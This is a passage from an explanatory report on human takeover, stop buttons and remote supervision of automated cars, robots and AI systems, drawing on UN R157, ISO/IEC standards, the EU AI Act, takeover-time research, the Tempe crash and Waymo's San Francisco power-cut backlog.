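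Those two kilometres are acceptable only because the car is still driving properly. The regulation requires the system to avoid collisions itself, including by stopping behind a stationary vehicle and by braking at full force when a collision is imminent. If the driver grabs the controls during an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay the handover until the danger has passed. The benchmark for this performance is an attentive human driver, but the system must meet it without relying on the person in the seat. The human fallback's main role is to continue the journey when the system no longer can.

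Severe failures are the exception. The regulation gives the driver the least support in these cases, even though safety depends most on the driver. If the car loses its power supply, its brakes or the pressure in a tyre, the stop manoeuvre may begin immediately. The system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, and only has to aim for a safe handover. The driver is not guaranteed ten seconds to take over, and the car is harder than usual to drive.

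The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, and its text is still changing. A supplement that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in 2025 restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can cope with the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. In September 2026 the responsible working party adopted a further draft on safety management and the information manufacturers must give about national traffic rules. The parties will vote on it in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries mention no change to the limits of 4, 10 and 30 seconds.

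### Control transfer in AI systems generally

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) extends the idea of a handover to all AI systems, including software that assesses loan applications. It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions, which is much broader than the driver rating in ISO 26262.

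A system is controllable in this sense if it presents its states well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. "Control points" are the places where a controller can apply an instruction, such as a switch or a software function. A transfer of control changes who holds these points. One party engages, which can include a confirmation, and the other disengages. In the lane keeping example, the control points are the steering wheel and pedals, and the attentiveness check is the confirmation.

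For a handover to work, a state has to last long enough for someone to act on it. TS 8200 therefore recommends that designers make states stable, and notes that this matters especially where a human controls the system. The states must also be identifiable. With deep learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data, designers cannot determine all possible outputs in advance, so ISO/IEC accepts that unidentified states can always exist.

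This acceptance is honest but hard to reconcile with the first condition. A dashboard can display "sensor failure" because an engineer anticipated sensor failures, but it has no message for a state that nobody has identified. The controller may still notice such a state from the system's physical behaviour, which TS 8200 recognises as a form of observation, but only if they are already watching. The specification is at least cautious about classification, since it counts uncertain states as unsafe.

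The introduction to TS 8200 also says that a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity and interrupt both sides as little as possible. Either side may be uncertain during the transfer, and designers should try to remove or reduce that uncertainty. For example, a dispatcher who takes over from train-scheduling software first has to learn which trains it has already rerouted, while more trains keep arriving. The software may not detect whether the dispatcher has taken over the whole network or one junction. "Reasonable" leaves far more to the designer than the ten seconds in Regulation 157. A specification that covers both trains and loans could hardly set one limit for everything, so someone has to set the limits for each product.

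TS 8200 relies on outside intervention, but the controller does not have to be a person. It can be "another external agent", and the document deliberately leaves open who or what is in charge. It treats a controllable AI system as a combination of two systems, one that performs the AI function and one that controls it. A developer could therefore meet the requirement for a controller by pairing an autonomous machine with a separate supervisory program. This makes TS 8200 usable for full autonomy, but it shifts the difficulty to the supervisory program, which may face the same unidentified states.

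### Medical equipment with a degree of autonomy

A surgical robot that stops halfway through shaping a bone leaves the patient with an unfinished operation, so someone has to be able to continue it. IEC's technical report TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment and medical electrical systems employing a degree of autonomy* (2017), guides manufacturers through risk management and usability engineering for such equipment. According to *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (2023), it was the first joint ISO and IEC standardisation document on autonomy.

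Under the report, manufacturers determine a device's degree of autonomy, not just whether it is autonomous, using four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. A device may perform one of these itself and leave the others to the operator. The worked examples include a powered exoskeleton, image-guided radiotherapy and an automated external defibrillator.

For medical equipment with a higher degree of autonomy, the usability guidance in TR 60601-4-1 has separate headings for the operator's situation awareness, reaction time, ability to detect malfunctions, and sensory input and response. These correspond closely to the steps of a driver taking over from an automated car. Because TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, it offers guidance on how to consider these factors, but the manufacturer still has to show that a particular nurse or surgeon can take over from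 a particular device.

Situation awareness is the most demanding item on that list. *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* cites the researcher Tamás Haidegger, who defines it as the operator's perception, comprehension and prediction of a robot's behaviour in its environment, and uses it to distinguish robots by how much human supervision they need. Regulation 157's attentiveness check covers perception at most. A driver who looks at the road passes it even without understanding why a lane is closed.

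### How quickly people take over

Most of the evidence on handing back control comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each time ran from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

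The circumstances make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, where other factors stayed the same:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
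| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

The handheld device matters because the car cannot control it. Under Regulation 157, the car suspends a film on its built-in screen, which the driver can ignore without putting anything down, but the driver may still be holding a phone. Age, by contrast, had no consistent effect.

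Drivers also take longer to respond when they are given more time. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier work by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These drivers may have been able to act sooner. But a car under Regulation 157 may already be braking after ten seconds, so a driver who responds at 15 seconds could take control during a stop manoeuvre.

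The ten seconds look generous judged by the averages alone, because they are nearly four times the mean. An earlier review summarised by Zhang and colleagues also considered ten seconds adequate, and another found that less than seven was too short for a fully distracted driver.

Average takeover times are the wrong basis for a safety limit. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual participants may have taken much longer than their group's mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found that groups with longer average times had a wider spread. Suppose the typical driver takes 4 seconds and one driver in six takes more than 6.6. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape common for reaction times, about 3% of drivers would need more than ten seconds. A ten-second limit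 would then fall short of the 99% commonly associated with a C1 controllability rating, even though the typical driver would have six seconds to spare.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* treats an average takeover time, 2.72 seconds, as the minimum a driver generally needs to regain control safely, although many drivers in the underlying studies took longer. The paper also reports tests of two real cars. When they reached the limits of their lane keeping, one requested a takeover on average 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Half a second is too short for any plausible takeover, so a driver of such a car must watch the road constantly to notice the problem before the car detects it.

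### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, which may not end the danger. A startled driver can grab the wheel in one second and swerve into the next lane. Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, which includes how hard the driver brakes and steers, how steadily the car stays in its lane and how close it comes to an obstacle.

A short takeover time is poor evidence of a safe takeover. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went together with stronger maximum acceleration, both lengthwise and sideways, and with more variation in lane position, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Haste did not necessarily cause the rough driving, because urgent situations both produce faster responses and require harder braking. In data from Zhang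 and colleagues, responses averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency.

Newer experiments try to measure what happens between looking and acting. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers in nine simulated takeovers, combining three traffic densities with three kinds of distraction. It used eye movements and questionnaires to assess situation awareness, which it compared with reaction time, drivers' own ratings and objective driving quality. A production car could track eye movements, but a driver could not complete a questionnaire during a takeover. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after 41 drivers regained control in a simulator, when their state of mind changes quickly and the risk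 is higher. Under Regulation 157, the system checks the driver's attentiveness before this period begins.

### Long periods with nothing to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against this use of people in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to. Operators are left to monitor the machine and to do the tasks that were too difficult for the designers to automate. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

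Bainbridge also argued that an operator who rarely controls a process by hand gradually loses the skill and lacks an active operator's up-to-date understanding of the process. The automation may conceal a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. When the automation hands over control, the operator faces an abnormal situation that requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training because they so rarely need intervention.

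She was writing about industrial plants, and part of her argument applies only loosely to cars. Most owners of a level 3 car still drive it by hand in towns, so they will not forget how to steer. But they will get less practice on motorways and almost none at taking over suddenly. The one-second improvement between first and second takeovers suggests that practice at taking over helps. Frequent takeovers would keep drivers well trained, but few people would buy a car that needed help every few minutes.

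Experiments reproduce very few of the conditions of a real takeover. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, participants performed a memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h. The takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took control, and each participant went through this nine times. The design suits the study's purpose of adapting the warning time to the driver, but in ordinary use a driver may be an hour into a trip home when the first request in three months arrives.

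Zhang and colleagues thought drowsiness and the duration of automated driving were both likely to affect takeover time, but left them out of their analysis because studies often did not record them. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) comes closer to real use, with 40 people each spending 50 minutes in a level 3 prototype on a closed track, about twice as long as in related studies. It tested whether a short conversation with an AI voice assistant near the end of the drive would counter fatigue. The paper cites earlier findings that alertness declines after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving.

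Laboratory conditions could also make people look slower than they would be on the road, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and participants may not hurry. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator realism, but only 5 of their 129 studies used a real car. On balance, the experiments probably show people closer to their best than their worst, because participants often wait only a few minutes and get several attempts. In the 2026 study of the first seconds after a handover, all the participants were also between 20 and 35 years old.

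The extreme case is handing control to someone who is asleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which participants lay back at 45 degrees and, in some drives, were allowed to sleep. When they had to take over, the system raised the backrest, sounded a tone every five seconds and announced that it would switch off in 30 seconds. The car then came to a standstill. Regulation 157 would not accept a sleeping user, but the set-up shows roughly how much more a car has to do before it can hand over to one.

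### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

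The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The operator heard an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving.

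The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had repeatedly looked at a phone during the trip, and the board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and its managers rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing camera.

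The Tempe case arguably proves little about people in general, because it involved a single operator who broke company rules. It also involved continuous supervision, not a level 3 takeover with a warning. This difference is less reassuring than it seems, because a level 3 user depends even more than a paid observer on the software detecting its own limit in time. The software in Tempe failed to do this, which made its warning useless.

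### What better monitoring, longer warnings and automatic stops leave unsolved

Manufacturers and regulators have responded to these problems with systems that monitor the driver, give more warning and stop the car if nobody responds. Each measure makes the design depend less on a perfectly prepared person, and Regulation 157 includes all three. The Tempe car had a camera but no system that alerted the operator in real time, and such a system might well have changed the outcome.

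Driver monitoring is good at detecting an empty seat or closed eyes, but much weaker at detecting a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. *When Context Dominates* (2026) created this condition by giving each driver a spoken memory task in some trials, which occupied the mind but left the eyes free. Monitoring also cannot restore a driver's lost ability to take over. If the driver has had a stroke, the car can only issue a request that the driver won't answer, and then stop.

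Longer warnings help distracted and sleepy people, but the car has to predict the problem in advance. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers more than a kilometre in thirty seconds. A map can show a motorway exit at that distance, but no on-board sensor can be expected to recognise a mattress on the road. Equipment failures may give no notice. People can also respond more slowly when they have more time, which uses up part of any extension. Requiring long warnings for planned events would be reasonable, but a safety argument should not rely on them for anything else.

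The automatic stop reduces dependence on people the most because it works even if the driver never responds. The manufacturer's safety argument must then include evidence that the car can find a suitable place, reach it and stop there, perhaps with a damaged sensor or brake. A system limited to 60 km/h may simply stop in its own lane, and the safety of that minimal risk condition depends on the traffic behind it. After the stop, Regulation 157 requires the system to switch off and forbids the car to move again without manual input, so a person still has to get it off the road.

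## Supervising and stopping the machine, nearby or from a distance

A driver who takes over from an automated car is sitting inside it. In a factory, the human fallback usually stands next to the machine and has the simpler task of noticing that something is wrong and stopping the machine. Some newer machines instead have a supervisor in a control room, who may be hundreds of kilometres away and responsible for many machines at once.

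### What a stop button assumes

ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. The machine then cuts power to its motors, either immediately or after braking under control. The standard applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The current edition dates from 2015, and ISO put it under periodic review in October 2025.

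The EU has a very similar rule in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires the emergency stop to work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. It also describes the device as "a backup to other safeguarding measures", so a manufacturer cannot leave out a guard because the machine has an emergency stop. ISO 26262 gives car makers more freedom by letting them count on the driver.

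A stop button relies on several conditions that can fail:

| What the button assumes | How this can fail |
|---|---|
| Someone is present | A warehouse robot works through the night on an empty floor |
| That person notices in time | A robot arm hits a worker before a colleague looks up |
| They can reach the button | The worker is pinned two metres away from it |
| Stopping makes people safer | A lifting robot stops with a patient in the air |

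Timing is often the weakest point of relying on a person to press a stop button. If a robot arm moves at 1.5 m/s, and a colleague needs one second to notice the danger and two more to reach the button, the arm could travel 4.5 metres in that time, which is further than most industrial arms can reach. The button will rarely prevent the first blow, but it can shorten the time someone stays trapped and protect whoever comes to help.

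Stopping a machine can also leave the original harm in place. If rollers have drawn in a worker's hand, they may need to reverse or open to release it. ISO 13850 accepts that reversal can be part of an emergency stop function but does not cover it, so the designer has to work out the reversal from other standards and the risk assessment.

One advantage of the button over automatic protection is that the person pressing it does not need to know what has gone wrong. A light beam reacts only when something interrupts it, but a worker may stop a robot because it smells of burning. Because the emergency stop is only a backup, removing the worker may barely change the calculated risk, but it still removes a protection against hazards the engineers did not list.

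### Industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the robot's tools, fences and controls.

Part 2 requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, according to a summary by the machinery safety consultancy IBF Solutions. A person triggers the emergency stop, while a protective device such as a light beam or floor scanner triggers the protective stop. The default performance level is c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop. Under ISO 13849, level c allows between one and three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level d allows fewer than one. Designers can depart from these defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

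The automatic protective stop therefore has to be more dependable than the emergency stop, which a person triggers. This is sensible because the protective stop acts every time someone walks into the robot's area, while the emergency stop may go unused for years. It also means that a conventional robot cell already relies mainly on automatic protection during normal production.

People have a more active role when they work inside the fence, for example to teach the robot a new movement. The operator then holds an enabling device, typically a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

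An enabling device avoids some of the assumptions behind the stop button. The operator does not have to reach for anything, and the robot stops if they let go, whether they decide to or faint. But someone has to hold the switch the whole time, so the device suits setup and repair work but is no use for a machine meant to run unattended.

Part 2 of the new edition has a new clause on local control, remote control and a "single point-of-control", according to the controls manufacturer IDEC. A single point of control prevents two people from commanding the robot at once. Without it, someone in an office could start a robot arm while a technician is working beside it. The European Union has a similar rule for machines with several control positions. Using one position must block the others, except for their stop controls, so that anyone can still stop the machine.

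### Robots outside the factory

Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes service robots that the public can approach, healthcare robots and consumer products. ISO 13482 covers some of these. Its 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants that support a person's movements, and carriers that transport people. ISO's committee has since drafted a revision to cover service robots more generally.

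In a home, the person nearest the stop button may also be the person in danger. Someone who needs a robot to get out of bed may be unable to reach across it to press a button. A two-wheeled carrier that balances by running its motors will fall over with its rider if its power is cut. The designer has to find a safe state for each phase of the task, which may mean lowering the person back onto the bed before the motors switch off.

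The 2014 edition also addresses hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. It requires the designer to keep the resulting risk acceptable, and so relies on the robot's design rather than on a trained operator. This is the right approach because a household cannot be expected to provide the training, supervision and stop drills of a factory.

### The supervisor in the control room

The Machinery Regulation has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless dumper in a quarry. It defines these machines as having a mode in which they ensure all their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. Road vehicles and aircraft largely fall outside the regulation, so these rules do not apply to robotaxis.

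The European Union requires such a machine to have a supervisory function "where relevant", meaning a device that lets a person at a distance receive information and alerts and send a few commands. The supervisor may start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but may not use the function to drive it around. Supervision does not have to be constant, but the machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

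Suppose the quarry dumper meets a rockfall across its route. Its control system must first protect people without help, because the regulation requires it to perform the safety functions itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both. The dumper then alerts the supervisor, who views the scene through cameras and decides whether to send it back to a safe place.

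This arrangement requires less attention from the supervisor than continuous watching. Elsewhere, the regulation directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits Bainbridge's warning about long watches. But the arrangement depends on good alerts, because the information from the machine must alert the supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations" that need intervention. If the dumper's software does not recognise the rockfall as a problem, the supervisor may have no reason to look at the screen.

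The supervisory function may allow remote orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. These conditions make sense for orders to start or move the machine, but read literally they also apply to the order to stop, so a supervisor whose camera has failed could not stop the dumper. The drafters probably expected the machine to have stopped by itself by then, and manufacturers will need to make sure that it does.

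A supervisory function also does not guarantee that the supervisor is paying attention. A dumper can be connected to a control room where the only person on duty is dealing with another machine. The regulation does not limit how long an alert can go unanswered or how many machines one person can supervise.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks that carry goods around warehouses and factories, including automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. The main protection is a personnel detection system, which has to stop the truck automatically before it hits someone in its path. The truck also has emergency stop buttons for people nearby.

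The standard still assumes that the workplace controls who enters and what they know, because it excludes trucks in areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards. A warehouse worker may know to stay out of a narrow aisle when a truck is coming, but a child in a shopping centre probably doesn't. A delivery robot on a pavement would therefore not meet one of the conditions of the same safety argument, even if its sensors were identical.

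### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU AI Act extends human oversight well beyond machinery. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
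- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it where necessary
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item relies on two of the stop button's assumptions, that someone will decide to use it and that a safe halt exists. Stopping software that screens job applications is usually harmless, because the applications can wait. If the software controls a moving machine, engineers first have to design the safe halt, and Article 14 gives no method for doing so.

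The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not set a general test of whether those people can notice a failure and intervene in time. A provider could therefore give overseers all the listed controls without measuring how often overseers use them correctly.

These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, so Article 14 does not directly govern a driverless taxi.

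### Remote driving and remote assistance

People can help driverless vehicles from a distance through remote driving or remote assistance. In remote driving, a person watches video from the vehicle and steers, accelerates and brakes it in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself, and a person responds to its requests for information, advice or confirmation. For example, the person might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked van.

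In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can advise a truck but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a request, the truck should still be able to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also said that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

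Tesla is the exception because, according to its reply, its remote operators can take direct control as a last resort. They can do so only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets the operators move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo also has a limited exception to "no remote driving". Its reply describes a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo had never used this tool outside training when it wrote the letter. The tool differs from Tesla's system, but partly in degree, since in both cases a person chooses a movement that the car could not arrange for itself.

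Remote driving requires shorter delays than remote assistance. A remote driver sees every hazard late, and every correction reaches the vehicle late. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h and about 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 16 km/h. When an assistant reports that a road is closed, a delay of a few seconds is usually acceptable, as long as the vehicle keeps avoiding collisions by itself.

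The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers, compares their one-way delays:

| Company | Reported delay between vehicle and remote staff |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, and 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres and 250 ms to those abroad (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent and 80 ms back |
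| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

The senator's staff treat the longer delays as a safety risk and cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The figures are more worrying for Tesla, which permits direct control and gave no figures of its own, than for a company whose staff only give advice. For remote assistance, the time a person takes to understand the question matters much more than the network delay. Waymo puts the average time from request to response at "a matter of seconds", many times the network delay.

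Wrong advice may be a bigger problem than late advice. All the companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, and Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. But his office describes a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

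A car can reject a remote assistant's proposed path if its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It is much less able to check the assistant's advice on a question it could not answer itself, such as whether a bus is loading children. The car's safety then depends partly on the assistant's judgement, even though the assistant never drives it.

How often vehicles depend on such judgements is unknown, because none of the seven companies disclosed how frequently remote staff step in. The senator's staff argue that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, but that depends on the kind of help. Asking someone to check whether a passenger left rubbish on the seat does not make a car's driving less autonomous. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The kinds of request changed,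 but without the totals it is unclear whether the number of requests fell.

### How many people a fleet needs

The staffing of a remote assistance centre depends on the number of vehicles, how often each asks for help and how long each answer takes. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each ask once every two hours, with an average of 30 seconds per request:

1,000 × 0.5 requests an hour × 30 seconds = 15,000 seconds of work an hour.

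One person can do 3,600 seconds of work in an hour, so the requests keep about four people busy (4.2, to be exact). The centre needs a few more than that, because requests sometimes arrive together. If they arrive at random and independently, and the time to answer them varies in the way that queueing models usually assume, the average wait before someone picks up a request is:

| People on duty | Average wait |
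|---|---|
| 5 | 22 seconds |
| 6 | 5 seconds |
| 8 | Less than 1 second |

Eight people therefore seem ample for 1,000 vehicles. But if an event such as a flood or a power cut affected the whole fleet, and every vehicle needed help every five minutes, the centre would receive 12,000 requests an hour. Handling them would take 100 people, even though no individual vehicle had a fault and each assistant was working as quickly as before.

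If only the original eight people are on duty, they can answer 16 requests a minute. If each vehicle waits in place for an answer, then drives for five minutes before it has to ask again, the queue settles with about 80 vehicles driving at any moment and more than 900 waiting. The average wait is nearly an hour, and adding two or three people barely helps.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence, as it was for the alarm and relief valve in the chemical plant. A fleet is especially likely to violate this assumption because its vehicles share software and tend to have trouble in the same situations.

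A company can respond by hiring more people, answering each question faster, reducing the number of questions, or taking vehicles off the road. Hiring for the worst day is expensive because most of the 100 people would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. According to its reply, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available.

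### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city and disrupted Waymo's fleet. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars had crowded the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

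Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company designed its cars to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that its choice was safe. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which led to a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

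Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages. But a check that makes one car safer can cause trouble when hundreds of cars carry it out at once. As the outage continued and the city asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. At 400,000 rides a week, that is one agent for about 34 rides an hour. Waymo's letter to the senator treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, so the ratio for a particular city or type of request may be quite different.

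If each request took 30 seconds, as in the invented example, 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one from each of the 3,000 vehicles about every 21 minutes. If every vehicle asked every five minutes, the company would need 300 people. Waymo's real demand on a normal day is probably well below what 70 people could handle, since Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

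The total work in San Francisco may not have been very large either. Even if all 7,000 crossings had each led to a 30-second request, they would have taken about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for a team of 70. The backlog therefore suggests that requests were bunched together, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or too few agents had the right certification and were free to help. Waymo has not published enough information to show which of these happened. Its figure of 70 agents also dates from February, and those agents serve all of Waymo's cities.

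Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of questions by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This is probably more effective than adding staff, because it addresses the source of the spike. But it solves the problem only for power cuts, and another event could make the whole fleet uncertain about something else. Waymo also said it would improve its emergency response protocols, which matters more for such events.

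Waymo's safety argument does not depend on remote staff answering quickly. The company says a car that loses contact with them can keep driving safely until it finds a place to pull over. But the outage showed that slow answers can still cause problems on the street. A car stopped in a junction may pose little danger to its passengers but delay a fire engine several streets away.

### Limits on delay, lost connections and workload

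The rules are strictest when a machine loses its connection. The European Union's regulation requires a machine driven by remote control to stop automatically and immediately in certain cases, including when it has received no validation signal "within a specified time". The machine's designer has to choose that time. With a limit of half a second, a dumper moving at 5 m/s would travel 2.5 metres before it began to brake.

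| Rule | Delay | Lost connection | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled machines | A time limit, but no figure | Must stop automatically | No limit |
| Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | No figure | Cannot operate without an active supervisory function | No limit |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No figure | No specific rule | No limit |
| US federal rules for remote assistance | No standard | No standard | No standard |

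The last row is based on findings from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which found no federal standards for remote assistance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, offers American companies a voluntary guide that covers training and responses to events. According to Waymo's reply, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed this guide. The power cut in December of that year still produced a backlog, so following the guide did not guarantee enough capacity for a disturbance on that scale.

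Shifts and breaks also vary by company. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's staff typically do seven and a half hours of active work. Differences between the jobs may justify some of this variation, but the companies have not published evidence linking their shift lengths to the quality of the advice.

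A fixed limit on vehicles per person would be easy to write into a standard and inspect, but it would be crude. A vehicle that requests help once a day needs far less support than one that requests it every hour, and a limit based on today's software could soon be out of date. A more useful rule would require the operator to show what happens to waiting vehicles when most of the fleet requests help at once. The operator could then add staff, reduce requests or run fewer vehicles, and a regulator could test the result in a simulated power cut.

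## Who decides when rules or goals conflict

Fisher and colleagues describe a failing drone that must either cross its geofence to land on empty ground or stay inside it and come down on a crowd. A trained pilot would cross the geofence, but the drone has no requirement to do so.

The drone has only seconds left, so it cannot hand over control or wait for an answer from a control room. It has to resolve the conflict itself unless someone did so before the flight.

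### The professional nobody specified

Fisher and colleagues trace this gap to the way regulators write rules. The rules are statements for people to interpret, and they take human abilities and attitudes for granted. To find what is missing, the researchers start from the human licence. If a machine does a job that people need a licence for, developers and regulators would work through four things:

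- what the licensing examiners test
- what the examiners assume without testing
- which laws apply, and when breaking them is justified
- what the controls assume about the person using them.

Tests for people do not transfer directly to software. A written exam works for pilots because human memory is limited, so candidates have to reason about the subject to answer. Software could store every answer and still be unable to apply any of them. Fisher and colleagues would instead test it in scenarios that require the knowledge. Some checks used for people, such as those for aggression or a big ego, are unnecessary for an autopilot.

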